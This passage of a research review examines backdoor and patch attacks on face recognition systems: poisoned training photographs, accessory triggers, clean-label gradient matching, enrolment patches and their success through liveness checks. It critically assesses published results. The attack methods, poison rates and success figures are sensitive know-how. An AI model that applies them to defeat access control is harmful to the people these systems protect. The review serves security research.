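Xue and colleagues, at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, objected that the Chicago wearers faced the camera at a convenient distance, and that the test photographs closely resembled the poisoned ones. At a real entrance, people turn their heads, stand too far away and walk through bad light. Their method, PTB ("physical transformations for backdoors"), changes the poisoned images during training to imitate these conditions.

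In each pass through the data, every poisoned image has a 50% chance of staying as it is. Otherwise the software scales it by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2, turns it sideways or up and down by up to 90 degrees, rotates it in the plane of the picture, changes its brightness and adds random noise. The network therefore trains on many variants of each of the 50 images.

The 100 people in the model came from the YouTube collection, with 100 training pictures and 20 test pictures each, and the clean model was 96.33% accurate. For the attacks, the researchers stuck objects on the attacker's face and took 20 photographs per setting, under simple conditions and under what they call complex ones. The table gives average attack success over five targets, in per cent:

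| Object | Simple, without PTB | Simple, with PTB | Complex, without PTB | Complex, with PTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square, forehead | 91 | 99 | 5 | 78 |
| Black square, chin | 87 | 97 | 10 | 75 |
| Black triangle | 96 | 97 | 11 | 82 |
| Black-framed glasses | 96 | 100 | 9 | 79 |

Without the transformations, the glasses backdoor's success rate fell from 96% under simple conditions to 9% under complex ones. Under complex conditions, transforming the poisoned images helped far more than adding more of them. In a test with one target and 5 to 100 poisoned images, 50 images gave 100% success under simple conditions. Under complex conditions, 50 images gave 15% without the transformations and 90% with them. Without the transformations, the rate was still low at 100 images.

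In *PTB*, the 2022 journal version, Xue, He and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second collection of faces. There, under complex conditions, the figure for the glasses rose from 13% to 85%, and the figure for the square rose from 21% to 78%.

However, only the poisoned images go through the transformations, and all of them are labelled with the target's name. A network could therefore lower its training loss by learning that a dark, tilted or noisy picture means the target, with or without glasses. The complex test photographs are dark, tilted or noisy too. Clean accuracy wouldn't reveal such a rule, because the researchers measured it on ordinary pictures. Testing the same attacker with a bare face under the same complex conditions would show whether the network had learned it, but the researchers didn't do this for the square, the triangle or the glasses. The figures of 75–82% are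 best read as an upper limit on what the objects themselves achieved.

The paper also describes all three objects in the main tests as stuck to the forehead area, so the glasses may not have sat where people wear them.

PTB also needs a stronger attacker than its description suggests. Xue and colleagues present it as data poisoning, in which the attacker only supplies images. But the transformations happen afresh in each training pass, and someone who only supplies images doesn't control training. A model's owner may unintentionally apply some of the same transformations. The Chicago group flipped, shifted and rotated its training images by up to 30 degrees, as developers with small datasets often do, and this may be one reason its sunglasses trigger held up well on poor pictures. The group's image-quality tests also involved blur, compression and noise, which probably disrupt a trigger less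 than a turned head does.

### Poisoned photographs with the right name on them

In all of these attacks, the poisoned photographs are labelled with the wrong person's name, which a careful checker can notice. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) asked whether an attack could work without wrong labels in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, the first version of a study that appeared in 2026 as *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*.

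The obvious approach, adding correctly labelled photographs of the target wearing the sunglasses, mostly fails because the network can already recognise the target by the face, so learning anything about the sunglasses helps it little. When a different person puts them on, the network still identifies that person correctly by their face.

Dao and colleagues instead take ordinary photographs of the target, without sunglasses, and change each pixel slightly. The most successful of their three methods, gradient matching, chooses the changes by looking at how training would respond to them. Let $L_{poi}$ be the loss on the altered pictures of the target with their correct name, and $L_{adv}$ the loss that would be low if the model named one chosen wearer in sunglasses as the target. A training step of size $\eta$ on the altered pictures moves the network's numbers $\theta$ by $-\eta \nabla L_{poi}$.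 To a first approximation, the other loss then changes by

$$\Delta L_{adv} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{poi} \cdot \nabla L_{adv}$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and $L_{adv}$ falls. Training the model to recognize the target from the altered pictures then also teaches it to mistake the wearer in sunglasses for the target, even though the training set contains no pictures of that wearer in sunglasses. The method adjusts the pixels to make the angle between the gradients as small as possible.

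The researchers photographed ten volunteers, nine men and one woman, all Asian. Besides the 9,790 pictures with accessories, they took 3,344 clean ones and another 8,104 for testing accidental activations. They used a ResNet50 pretrained on faces and tested the sunglasses on five randomly chosen pairs of wearer and target. The table gives attack success in per cent, averaged over ten runs. The rates in the headings are shares of the target's pictures, and brightness runs from 0 to 255:

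| Wearer and target | Target photographed in sunglasses, 10% | Changes of up to 8 levels, 10% | Up to 16 levels, 5% | Up to 16 levels, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 as 7 | 81.5 | 98.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| 2 as 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 99.4 |
| 4 as 3 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 96.4 | 98.6 |
| 6 as 8 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 97.8 | 98.3 |
| 9 as 5 | 0.0 | 51.4 | 95.6 | 97.8 |

With the stronger changes, the sunglasses worked for every pair, and clean accuracy stayed above 99%. The attack used only about 12 poisoned pictures at the 5% rate and 23 at the 10% rate. Because there are ten people, those rates are about 0.5% and 1% of all the training images. The 5% attack therefore poisoned the same share of the whole set as the attack by Xue and colleagues, who report their rate as 0.5% of all the images. Xue and colleagues poisoned a much larger share of the target's folder.

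Making the changes larger helped the attack more than altering more pictures. Averaged over the five pairs, changes of up to 8 levels succeeded 29% of the time at the 5% rate. Doubling the number of altered pictures raised this to 44%, while doubling the size of the changes raised it to 95%. Larger changes are also easier to see. Dao and colleagues say the altered pictures look no different from clean ones, but they also report a trade-off between how well the changes are hidden and how well the attack works, and they added a smoothing step to make the noise less noticeable.

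For the first pair, the model identified person 1 in sunglasses as person 7 in 26.21% of photographs, even with no poisoned pictures. Dao and colleagues think this happened because person 7 wears eyeglasses similar to the sunglasses. Attack success dropped sharply when they removed the training pictures that most resembled the trigger. In Chicago, correctly labeled photographs of volunteers in eyeglasses made the sunglasses backdoor more precise. In the first pair, the eyeglass wearer was the target, and the eyeglasses made the attack easier.

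The attack needs only about a dozen altered photographs, but Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the design of the owner's network, can alter pictures already in the training set, and has photographs of the wearer in the sunglasses from which to calculate the changes. The Berkeley attacker needed none of this. The backdoor is meant to work for one wearer, but other people and other objects sometimes set it off, which the group consider a main limitation. They reduced this by adding a penalty for responding to anyone but the chosen wearer when they calculated the changes.

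The 2026 version extends the clean data to 12,675 photographs of 100 people and tests the attack on owners who train only a final layer on top of a frozen network and on owners who retrain the whole network. Dao and colleagues report that the attack can work in both cases, and that it did better than attacks with mislabelled photographs in the hardest physical settings. One possible reason is that the altered pictures draw on the attacker's whole collection of sunglasses photographs, whereas each mislabelled picture contains only one view.

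## 2021 to 2026: models that compare faces instead of choosing from a list

Nearly all the backdoors described so far are in classifiers, where poisoned photographs can raise the model's output for the target. A deployed open-set model has no such output, so a backdoor has to move the wearer's embedding close to an enrolled one. It also has to leave other people's embeddings roughly where they were, or the system stops working for ordinary users.

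### Where mislabelled photographs send a face

An open-set model does have names to choose from during training. Its developers add a temporary last layer that holds one direction $W_j$ for each person $j$ in the training set. ArcFace, a common training method, uses the angle $\theta_j$ between a photograph's embedding and each of these directions. For a photograph labelled as person $y$, the loss is

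$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)} + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale and $m$ is a margin that makes the task harder. With a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, a photograph 30 degrees from its own person's direction counts as if it were 59 degrees away, so training keeps pulling it closer. Afterwards the developers discard the layer and keep the network that produces the embeddings.

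If an attacker adds pictures of many people in sunglasses to the training data, all labelled as person $t$, training pulls the embeddings of faces in sunglasses towards $W_t$. This helps the attacker only if someone enrolled in the finished system has an embedding near $W_t$, because otherwise the wearer matches no one. Person $t$ would have one if enrolled, but the people enrolled in an open-set system are usually not in its training data.

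An accomplice can solve this problem by wearing the sunglasses in their own enrolment photograph. The accomplice's stored embedding then also lies near $W_t$, and anyone who later puts on the same sunglasses may match it. Researchers call this an all-to-one attack. If the stored embedding and the later wearer's embedding are both within 30 degrees of $W_t$, the angle between them is at most 60 degrees, so their cosine is at least 0.5.

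### A face that matches everyone

In *A Master Key Backdoor* (2021), Guo, Tondi and Barni describe an attack on face verification that needs neither an accomplice nor a worn accessory. They used a Siamese network, which takes two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. The trigger is the attacker's own face, and the network learns to report a match whenever either photograph shows it. The attacker can therefore impersonate any enrolled user, including people who enrol after the attack. They report a high success rate with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

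That success may depend on how the network decides whether two faces match. A Siamese network can include trained layers that make the comparison, and these can learn to report a match whenever one particular face appears. In a system that compares embeddings by their cosine, one embedding can't have a high cosine with everyone else's. If $n$ enrolled embeddings are all at right angles to each other, the highest cosine that a single embedding can have with all of them at once is $1/\sqrt{n}$. At a match threshold of 0.4, one embedding could therefore match at most six people. Different people's embeddings are not exactly at right angles, but a good extractor keeps them well apart.

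In *On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2026) tried to plant such a universal backdoor in five modern extractors, using added patterns instead of the attacker's face. The backdoor's success rate never exceeded 15.2%, and the highest rates were in the models that had trained worst.

### Green glasses and bandanas drawn by an image generator

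Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) returned to accessories in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*. They used an image generator to redraw each photograph with green glasses or a bandana added, so the object's shape, angle and lighting varied from picture to picture. A second AI model checked the results, and the software retried poor edits up to three times. Earlier groups had either photographed people wearing an accessory or pasted the same flat picture of it onto every face.

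The researchers poisoned 1% of CASIA-WebFace, a collection of about 500,000 photographs of 10,575 people, and trained a ResNet-50 on it with ArcFace. They labelled all of the roughly 5,000 poisoned photographs as one person, while the average person in the collection has about 47 photographs. If the target had an average number, 99% of the photographs in the target's folder showed somebody else, and anyone who sorted the folders by size would have found it immediately.

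For the physical test, the group photographed participants from various angles, taking 50 pictures with a trigger and 50 without, and combined them into pairs. They don't give the number of participants. The table shows attack success in per cent:

| Trigger in the training pictures | Test pictures edited the same way | Edited pictures, printed and rephotographed | Real object on a real face |
|---|---|---|---|
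| Green glasses, drawn by the generator | 91.07 | 83.96 | 80.52 |
| Bandana, drawn by the generator | 98.98 | 94.47 | 91.64 |
| Green glasses, pasted | 91.30 | 59.17 | 63.31 |
| Chessboard patch, pasted | 84.79 | 58.08 | 68.78 |

In the last column, participants wore the glasses or bandanas, or had a printed chessboard stuck to their faces. On real photographs without a trigger, the model with the generated glasses was 95.60% accurate and the one with the bandana was 93.59% accurate. Generated glasses carried over to real ones better than pasted glasses, which is plausible because the model was trained on images of them from more angles. But the 17-point gap comes from 50 photographs of an unknown number of faces, and pairs that reuse the same photographs are not independent.

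The success rates may also start from a high baseline. Two other triggers that Wang and colleagues tried, a faint wave pattern and a slight warping of the image, scored between 47% and 50% in the first two tests. The team tested on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), whose standard test has 6,000 pairs of photos, half of which show the same person twice. If correct matches on those pairs count as successes, an attack that does nothing would score about 50%. If the physical pairs are split the same way, the 80.52% for real glasses would then mean that about 61% of pairs of different people matched, and the 91.64% for bandanas would mean about 83%. A clean model's score on the same pairs would show whether the baseline is this high.

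### Why closed-set backdoors failed

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, tested the classifier attacks on face comparison. They trained networks to tell 5 to 100 people apart, with a backdoor planted in the usual way, and then used these networks to compare faces. The triggers were a mask, a hat, a red square and two kinds of sunglasses, which they call digital and physical. The digital sunglasses are edited into the picture. The label "physical" doesn't necessarily mean that volunteers wore sunglasses for the study, since the photographs come from two existing collections, LFW and WebFace.

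The researchers report false non-match rates at several fixed false match rates. On triggered photographs, this is how often the trigger fails to produce a match with the target, so an attacker wants a low figure. The table gives the rates for clean and triggered photographs, in per cent, for the ArcFace model on WebFace, at a false match rate of one in 1,000:

| Trigger | Trained on 10 people: clean | Trained on 10 people: triggered | Trained on 100 people: clean | Trained on 100 people: triggered |
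|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital sunglasses | 92.0 | 73.9 | 57.2 | 22.6 |
| Physical sunglasses | 89.7 | 62.5 | 51.2 | 53.5 |
| Hat | 89.6 | 31.7 | 52.3 | 27.0 |
| Red square | 94.9 | 85.2 | 65.6 | 34.8 |

A system that fails to recognise its own users more than half the time is unusable, however well its backdoor works. Three untampered extractors trained by Le Roux and colleagues failed to recognise users between 4.7% and 16.7% of the time at the same false match rate, although on different photographs. The attack also worked comparatively well on ArcFace. On MagFace, another of the four models, triggered photographs failed to match the target between 75.5% and 99.1% of the time, even after training on 100 people.

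A backdoor's measured success can depend heavily on the match threshold, which the operator sets. For the ArcFace model trained on 100 people with the physical sunglasses, the attack succeeded in 18.7% of triggered comparisons at a false match rate of one in 10,000, and in 96.4% at a rate of one in ten. The second setting would be impractical for a door, because it would let in about one in ten strangers.

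Voth and colleagues conclude that closed-set attacks do not carry over to open-set recognition. Their figures support this for small classifiers reused as extractors, but the poison may not be the main reason. Errors on clean photographs fell steeply as the number of people in training rose. A network trained on ten people has little chance to learn to tell strangers apart, with or without a backdoor. A clean classifier trained on the same 100 people would show how much damage the poison did. The Shenzhen group had already used mislabelled photographs alone to plant a backdoor in a model trained on more than 10,000 people, and the model's accuracy on clean photographs stayed around 96%.

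### A loss with a separate term for the trigger

The second contribution of Voth and colleagues is a training objective that they call Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. One of them, Leonidas Dane, had introduced it in a bachelor's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2023). The loss has two parts, one for normal behaviour when the trigger is absent and one for the attacker's behaviour when it is present. A simplified objective that does the same two jobs, though not the published formula, would be

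$$L = \lVert f(x) - f_0(x) \rVert^2 + \lVert f(x') - e \rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the model in training, $f_0$ a clean copy of it, $x$ an ordinary photograph, $x'$ the same photograph with the trigger, and $e$ the embedding that the attacker wants triggered faces to have. If $f$ starts out identical to $f_0$, the first term is zero and the second is large. Training then moves the triggered faces towards $e$, and any change that disturbs clean faces on the way adds to the first term. Mislabelled photographs give no such direct protection to clean embeddings.

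Dane describes the method as highly effective. It requires a more powerful attacker than the accessory experiments assumed, because someone who only contributes photographs can't choose the loss function. Dane has a supplier in mind, since companies often outsource the development of such models. A supplier is closer to the attacker in *BadNets*, who trains the model for a customer, than to the Berkeley insider with a few dozen pictures.

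### Poisoned data alone can be enough

Le Roux and colleagues, at the French company Thales and the research institute Inria, tested whether an all-to-one backdoor needs a special loss. They took five extractors trained with ArcFace or similar methods and trained them further on data in which 5% of the pictures carried a trigger and the target's label. The smallest trigger was a square of random pixels in the corner of the face, covering about 2% of the image. Different people with the same trigger then matched each other in all or nearly all comparisons. In one extractor, MobileFaceNet, training with the square raised the false non-match rate on clean faces only from 7.3% to 8.5%, at a false match rate of one in 1,000.

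The group present this as the first such attack on this type of extractor to use data alone, although the Shenzhen study had done something similar with glasses and bandanas. Two groups have therefore found that mislabelled pictures can plant a backdoor in a properly trained extractor, so the failure of the small classifiers doesn't mean that open-set systems in general are safe.

The attack needed more poisoned photographs here than the few dozen that were generally enough for the classifiers. With the square on MobileFaceNet, success stayed above 96% on every test collection as the poison rate fell from 5% to 0.05%. At 0.01%, about the rate that had been enough at Berkeley in 2017, success fell to between 0.4% and 4.2%. The training collection, MS1MV2, has about 5.8 million pictures, so about 580 poisoned pictures were too few.

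Le Roux and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. The network adjusts itself after each batch of 1,024 pictures. A poisoned picture appears in about every second batch at 0.05% but only about every tenth at 0.01%, which may give the network time to unlearn the square before it appears again. They tested only one trigger on one network, and no rates between these two, so the exact limit is unknown. If they are right, a very large training set with a cap on the number of pictures per person gives an operator some protection.

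The group also noticed that extractors trained from scratch learn the poisoned identity faster than real ones, presumably because a fixed square is easier to learn than a face. They had the training software drop the ten identities that the network learned fastest in the early batches. This removed the poisoned identity and stopped the backdoor, but it also discarded the pictures of about nine real people whose data was clean. Real sunglasses look different in every photograph, so a network might learn them more slowly, and the method might then miss the poisoned identity.

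### Detection, alignment and the check for a live face

The systems that Le Roux and colleagues built have two more steps between the detector and the extractor. The detector locates the eyes and other landmarks, and alignment software rotates and scales the face to put the eyes in a standard position. A liveness model, also called an antispoofer, then rejects printed photographs and screens before the extractor produces an embedding. The group combined two detectors, two liveness models and five extractors into 20 systems. They ran 15 attack cases: four against detectors, four against liveness models and seven against extractors. They pasted the triggers into the pictures before the detection step.

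To score a whole system, they multiply three shares:

$$\text{survival rate} = D \times A \times M$$

$D$ is the share of triggered faces that the detector finds, $A$ the share of those that pass the liveness check, and $M$ the share of pairs of different people, both with the trigger, that the extractor then matches. The results below, in per cent, are for one of the 20 combinations, which used MobileFaceNet as the extractor:

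| Trigger | Model with the backdoor | $D$ | $A$ | $M$ | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | liveness | 97.0 | 86.6 | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| Small square | liveness | 99.3 | 43.3 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Patch optimised by computer | liveness | 99.1 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Small square | extractor | 99.0 | 20.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 |
| Wave pattern over the face | extractor | 94.2 | 79.4 | 95.3 | 71.3 |
| Wave pattern over the face | detector | 97.4 | 97.6 | 98.3 | 93.4 |

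The steps after face detection hindered these triggers, though detection itself did not. Tested on its own, the backdoored liveness model accepted at least 99.9% of fake faces with any of its triggers. Inside the full system, it accepted only 7.0% of those with the optimised patch, probably because alignment damaged the patch's fine pattern. It accepted 86.6% of those with the glasses, which are large and simple. Alignment also helps the glasses in one respect, because it puts everyone's eyes, and therefore the glasses, in the same place.

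The extractor in the glasses row is clean, yet it matched 62.5% of pairs of different people who both had the glasses. The pasted glasses cover the eyes with the same pixels on every face, which evidently makes an untampered model match different people. The backdoor in this case only gets a fake face past the liveness check, and the glasses cause the false match without a backdoor. The threshold probably contributes too. The clean extractor also matched about 3% of pairs of different people who had only the small square or the patch, which suggests a far looser threshold than one that allows one false match in 1,000.

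The wave pattern has the same problem. A clean extractor already matched 89.6% of strangers who had it, so the 95.3% after poisoning is a small gain, although the clean figure comes from fake faces and the poisoned figure from live ones. Only the small square gives clear evidence of a backdoor in the extractor, because its match rate rose from 2.9% to 97.8%. Any test of glasses on an open-set model needs the same comparison with a clean model, particularly if both people wear them.

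The survival rate also includes the liveness check only once, while an all-to-one attack has to pass it twice, at enrolment and again at the door. With the small square in the extractor and one attempt each for the accomplice and the attacker, the chance of success would be about $(0.990 \times 0.205)^2 \times 0.978$, or 4%, instead of 19.8%. Letting the accomplice retry the enrolment would raise the chance again.

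The most successful attack in the table backdoors the detector and leaves the extractor unchanged. When the pattern is present, the detector outputs landmarks rotated by 30 degrees, so the alignment software turns the face the wrong way. The clean extractor has never been given faces at that angle, and it produces such similar embeddings for them that 98.3% of pairs of different people match.

### Tests with live people

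The glasses in these system tests were only digital. For a test with real people, Le Roux and colleagues chose a beige sticky note held in the hand. They photographed the note 20 times from different angles, used the pictures to poison a MobileFaceNet extractor, and put the extractor behind a working detector and liveness model. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with edited pictures. They then photographed ten people holding the note in nine sessions over two days. The survival rate was about 70% when both pictures in a pair came from the same day and about 20% when they came from different days.

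The lower figure is closer to what an attacker would face, since an accomplice would normally enrol on one day and the attacker arrive on another. The group suggest that changes in lighting and other conditions caused the drop. The note also stopped working when fingers covered two of its sides, when somebody drew a large circle on it, or when squeezing made its surface unevenly lit. The group did better with another object that isn't an accessory, a sheet of paper printed with a pattern that makes a backdoored detector report a face where there is none. The survival rate was above 95% when the accomplice and the attacker both used it.

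The one clear test of real accessories on a backdoored open-set model used participants whom Wang and colleagues photographed in green glasses and bandanas. It tested the extractor on aligned faces, without a liveness check. The 2024 face-matching study by Chen and colleagues included physical tests and commercial services, but in that attack the trigger is introduced at enrolment and the model is not tampered with.

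*FIDA* (Zhiyang Chen, 2026) plants a backdoor in face encoders that learn without identity labels. Because there are no labels to falsify, the attacker changes the training objective instead. Earlier backdoors tended to give triggered faces embeddings that changed unusually little when the picture was slightly disturbed, and some defences look for this. FIDA trains the encoder to make triggered embeddings more sensitive to such disturbances. The abstract reports a high success rate with "subtle semantic triggers" but does not mention tests on live wearers. The added sensitivity could make the attack less reliable on a moving face in changing light.

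None of these studies tested a person wearing real sunglasses on a complete system with a backdoored extractor. The sticky note results are a poor guide to how sunglasses would perform, since sunglasses stay in place and no fingers cover them. Sunglasses might work more consistently from one day to the next, but they also hide the eyes, and an unmodified liveness model may reject them.

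## Being taken for someone else or not being recognised

The attackers in the accessory experiments want impersonation, where the system mistakes whoever wears the object for a particular other person. Others might want evasion, where the system doesn't recognise the wearer at all. Evasion is usually easier to achieve but harder to attribute to a backdoor, because sunglasses can prevent even a model that nobody has tampered with from recognising a face.

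### At a door and on a watch list

A door with face recognition opens when the camera's photograph matches someone with access, so an intruder has to impersonate one of those people. Evading recognition would leave the door shut, and helps only where the system exists to keep certain people out, such as in a shop that admits everyone except those it has banned.

A match with anyone on a watch list raises an alarm, so a wanted person gains little by passing for someone else on the list. They need to score below the threshold against every record, including their own. In a police search without a threshold, they need to stay off the list of candidates that the software returns. Impersonation can also cause harm in such a search by putting an innocent person at the top of the list. In *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) cite wrongful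 arrests after such searches as their reason for studying how much sunglasses reduce accuracy.

A closed-set model outputs one name per photograph. If it gives the target's name to a photograph of someone else, it has failed to recognise the wearer, so every successful impersonation is also an evasion. Not every evasion is a successful impersonation, because a model that fails to recognise the wearer may give any of the other names.

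In an open-set system the two goals are separate conditions. Let $x'$ be a photograph of the wearer with the object on, $y_w$ the wearer's own enrolled embedding and $y_t$ the target's:

$$\text{impersonation: } \cos(f(x'), y_t) > \delta \qquad\qquad \text{evasion: } \cos(f(x'), y_w) \le \delta$$

Suppose $y_w$ and $y_t$ are at right angles and the object moves the wearer's embedding halfway from one to the other. Its cosine with each is then 0.71, so at a threshold of 0.4 the system matches the wearer to both people. The wearer could open a door that admits the target, but a system checking for the wearer on a watch list would still flag them as themselves.

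In *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a person is both taken for someone else and not recognised as himself. They measure the distance between photographs, where smaller means more alike, and count anything below 0.25 as a match. In their backdoored model, a photograph of Bruce Lee is 1.32 from one of the actor Rowan Atkinson. When a checkerboard pattern is added to the photograph of Lee, its distance to the one of Atkinson falls to 0.19, while its distance to another photograph of Lee is 0.87.

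Evading recognition is easier than impersonating a chosen person because nearly any large change to the face's embedding is enough. If a worn object gave the embedding a random direction in a 512-dimensional space, the wearer would almost always evade recognition, but the chance of reaching a cosine similarity of at least 0.4 with a given person would be less than one in a billion billion.

### What sunglasses do to a clean model

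To measure the effect of sunglasses, Tian and colleagues used a commercial app to add them to 15,088 high-quality photographs, so that the two versions of each photograph differed in nothing else. They used each person's most recent picture to search older pictures without sunglasses. They ran the search with two untampered extractors, one trained with ArcFace and one with a similar method called AdaFace.

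D-prime measures a change as the distance between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. Sunglasses shifted the best score between two pictures of the same person by a d-prime of 2.6 to 2.8, depending on the extractor and on whether the people were men or women. The best score against a stranger shifted by only 0.3 to 0.5. Strong blur, or shrinking the face to 37 by 37 pixels, affected same-person scores about as much as sunglasses did.

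A shift of that size can greatly increase false rejections in a system with a threshold. If the threshold normally rejects 1% of photographs of the right person, the scores follow a bell curve, and sunglasses lower them all by 2.7 standard deviations, the system would reject about 65%. A ranked search would be less affected, since Tian and colleagues found that same-person and stranger scores still formed separable groups when the photographs were otherwise good. The loss was much larger when photographs with sunglasses were also blurred or low in resolution.

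Real sunglasses may lower similarity more than the app's versions do. They did in a check on an older collection of photographs, possibly because of bright reflections. The effect also depends on the model. Sunglasses are rare in existing training sets, and Tian and colleagues greatly reduced the error rate by including more of them in training.

People also go unrecognised without any accessory. Chen and colleagues at Zhejiang University, who wrote the 2024 study of enrolment attacks, surveyed 73 users of face recognition, most of them students. Of the 73, 59 said a system had failed to recognise them at some time, and 35 said one had mistaken them for someone else. The survey doesn't measure how often this happened to each person.

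An accessory such as sunglasses can prevent recognition even without a backdoor, so a study of evasion has to photograph people wearing it and run the same pictures through a backdoored model and a clean one. If the backdoored model failed to recognise 70% of people in sunglasses and the clean model failed to recognise 65%, the backdoor would account for five percentage points and the sunglasses for most of the rest.

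### The missing baseline

In the Chicago study, Wenger and colleagues report that their clean models were 99–100% accurate on photographs without the objects, but they don't give the models' accuracy on photographs with them. Their table lists a 10% attack success rate for the clean models, but this doesn't show how well those models recognise people wearing the objects. Any model that chooses among ten people averages 10% across all ten targets, however often it misidentifies a covered face.

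Some later researchers did test an accessory on an untampered model, but they tested for impersonation. Dao and colleagues found that a clean model mistook one volunteer in sunglasses for the chosen target in about a quarter of photographs. Le Roux and colleagues found that a clean extractor matched most pairs of different people when the same glasses were pasted onto both faces. Neither result shows how often wearers stopped matching their own records.

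None of the accessory studies discussed so far trained a backdoor for evasion, and Le Roux and colleagues expressly exclude evasion from their system tests. Their attempt at a universal backdoor comes closest. In one version, they added a trigger to random photographs and shuffled the names, which could train the network to ignore whose face it is. But they measured how often triggered faces matched other people, whereas evasion depends on whether the wearer fails to match their own record. There is too little evidence to say whether a worn trigger would help someone evade recognition much more than a large pair of dark glasses already does.

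### Any wearer, or one impostor and one victim

Impersonation backdoors differ in who can use them. Unnervik and colleagues call a backdoor all-to-one if the trigger works for anyone, and one-to-one if it works only for one chosen impostor, whom the system then mistakes for one chosen victim.

A one-to-one backdoor doesn't need an accomplice to enrol wearing the trigger, because the impostor has to match the victim's ordinary photograph. However, the attacker must choose both the impostor and the victim before training. The backdoor is also harder for the network to learn, since it must still recognise the impostor correctly without the trigger but give the same face a very different embedding when the trigger appears.

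Unnervik and colleagues trained one-to-one backdoors into FaceNet, an open-set extractor, with impostors and victims picked at random. A large checkerboard trigger worked 98.7% of the time on average, and clean accuracy fell from about 86% to 84%. A small square averaged 39%, with a standard deviation of 43 points, so some networks learned it well and others hardly at all. The results suggest that a one-to-one backdoor needs a conspicuous trigger. Because software added both patterns to the pictures, the results don't show how such a backdoor would work with real glasses.

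The two kinds also need different tests. To show that a trigger works for anyone, researchers have to try it on people who were not in the poisoned photographs, as the Berkeley group did with its five friends. To test a one-to-one backdoor, they have to put the object on other people and check that the system still recognises them. When Dao and colleagues aimed at a single wearer, the system sometimes failed to recognise other people wearing the object.

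### An attack at enrolment

An attacker can get much the same result as an all-to-one backdoor without altering the training data. In Chen and colleagues' Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA), an insider enrols while wearing a printed patch on the face. Other people wearing a copy of the patch can then match the insider's record. The researchers have in mind an insider such as a student who sells access to a university building.

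Clean extractors rely heavily on a few parts of the face to tell people apart, and the attack exploits this. When Chen and colleagues covered the eyes and nose in 1,000 pairs of photographs of different people, the model's embeddings of the two faces in a pair became much more similar. Covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. The patch covers some of the distinguishing features with the same computer-designed pattern on every wearer, so different wearers get similar embeddings.

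The digital tests used six extractors, patches for five insiders, and 500 photographs of other people from each of four collections. The researchers set the match threshold at 0.35, a little stricter than the models' own settings. The attack always worked on the extractor used to design the patch. On the other five, average success ranged from 74% to 98% depending on the photographs used in the design, and the lowest single result was 52%. Without a patch, at most 1.5% of strangers matched.

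The attack succeeded far more often when the insider wore the patch at enrolment. The best version of FIBA averaged 98% success on those five extractors, compared with 35% when the insider enrolled with a bare face and only the intruder wore a patch, designed to resemble the insider.

For the physical tests on five commercial services, Chen and colleagues made patches for five volunteers, and five others wore printed copies. Each service therefore faced 25 combinations of insider and intruder. The researchers enrolled the insiders once with edited pictures and once with photographs of them wearing the printed patch:

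| Service | All pictures edited (%) | Edited enrolment picture, real wearer | Photographed enrolment, real wearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100 | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Face++ | 100 | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Alibaba | 99.6 | 15 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Tencent | 42.7 | 6 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Huawei | 18.6 | 4 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

Across the five services, the attack succeeded in 72 of 125 physical trials (58%) with either form of enrolment. Success rates differed between services by too much to be chance. But each service's figure comes from the same small group of volunteers, and even if the trials were independent, 24 successes in 25 would give a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99.9%.

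The three devices were face recognition terminals with liveness checks. The attack worked in 13 of 25 trials on one, all 25 on another and 5 of 25 on the third. The paper gives the first result as 42%, but 13 of 25 is 52%. In each trial, wearers could adjust the patch and try up to three times. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, 5 of 25 would correspond to about 7% per try, and 13 of 25 to about 22%. The paper gives two conflicting lists of which maker's device is which, so it is unclear whose terminal resisted the attack best.

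The 100% in the study's headline claims is therefore a peak, which all three devices reached only when the intruders also wore ordinary face masks that left little of their own faces to compare. Chen and colleagues report no trial with masks but without the patch, which would show how readily the devices confused masked strangers. They also report no trial with a plain patch of the same size, so the physical results don't separate the pattern's effect from the effect of covering the face.

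They also report success rates above 95% under different lighting and above 85% at different angles. In these tests, they pasted the printed patch into photographs and changed the light and angle with software. They tested only ArcSoft, one of the two services the attack fooled most often.

Le Roux and colleagues rebuilt the attack and ran it digitally through their complete systems. Its survival rate was typically 22–26%. The extractors matched more than 90% of the pairs that reached them, but the liveness models stopped about three quarters of the patched faces. As with their other attacks, the rate counts only one liveness check. If the insider and the intruder each had to pass one in a single attempt, about 6% of pairs would succeed in a typical system.

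Chen and colleagues tried one defence, retraining an extractor to tell people apart even when the same disturbance appeared on every face. Similarity between patched faces fell at first but rose again as training went on, while accuracy on ordinary faces slipped and eventually collapsed. They also advise operators to check enrolment pictures for patches, require a live face at enrolment, ask for a PIN as well, and have users take off face masks, but they didn't test these measures. Supervising enrolment would probably help too, since the users they surveyed said they had rarely been watched while enrolling.

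### Whether "backdoor" is the right word

FIBA isn't a backdoor if the term means a hidden behaviour trained into a model. The attack doesn't change the extractor; the attacker plants a record in the database. Le Roux and colleagues therefore class it as an adversarial example introduced at enrolment, which puts it closer to the printed glasses frames of 2016 than to the Berkeley sunglasses.

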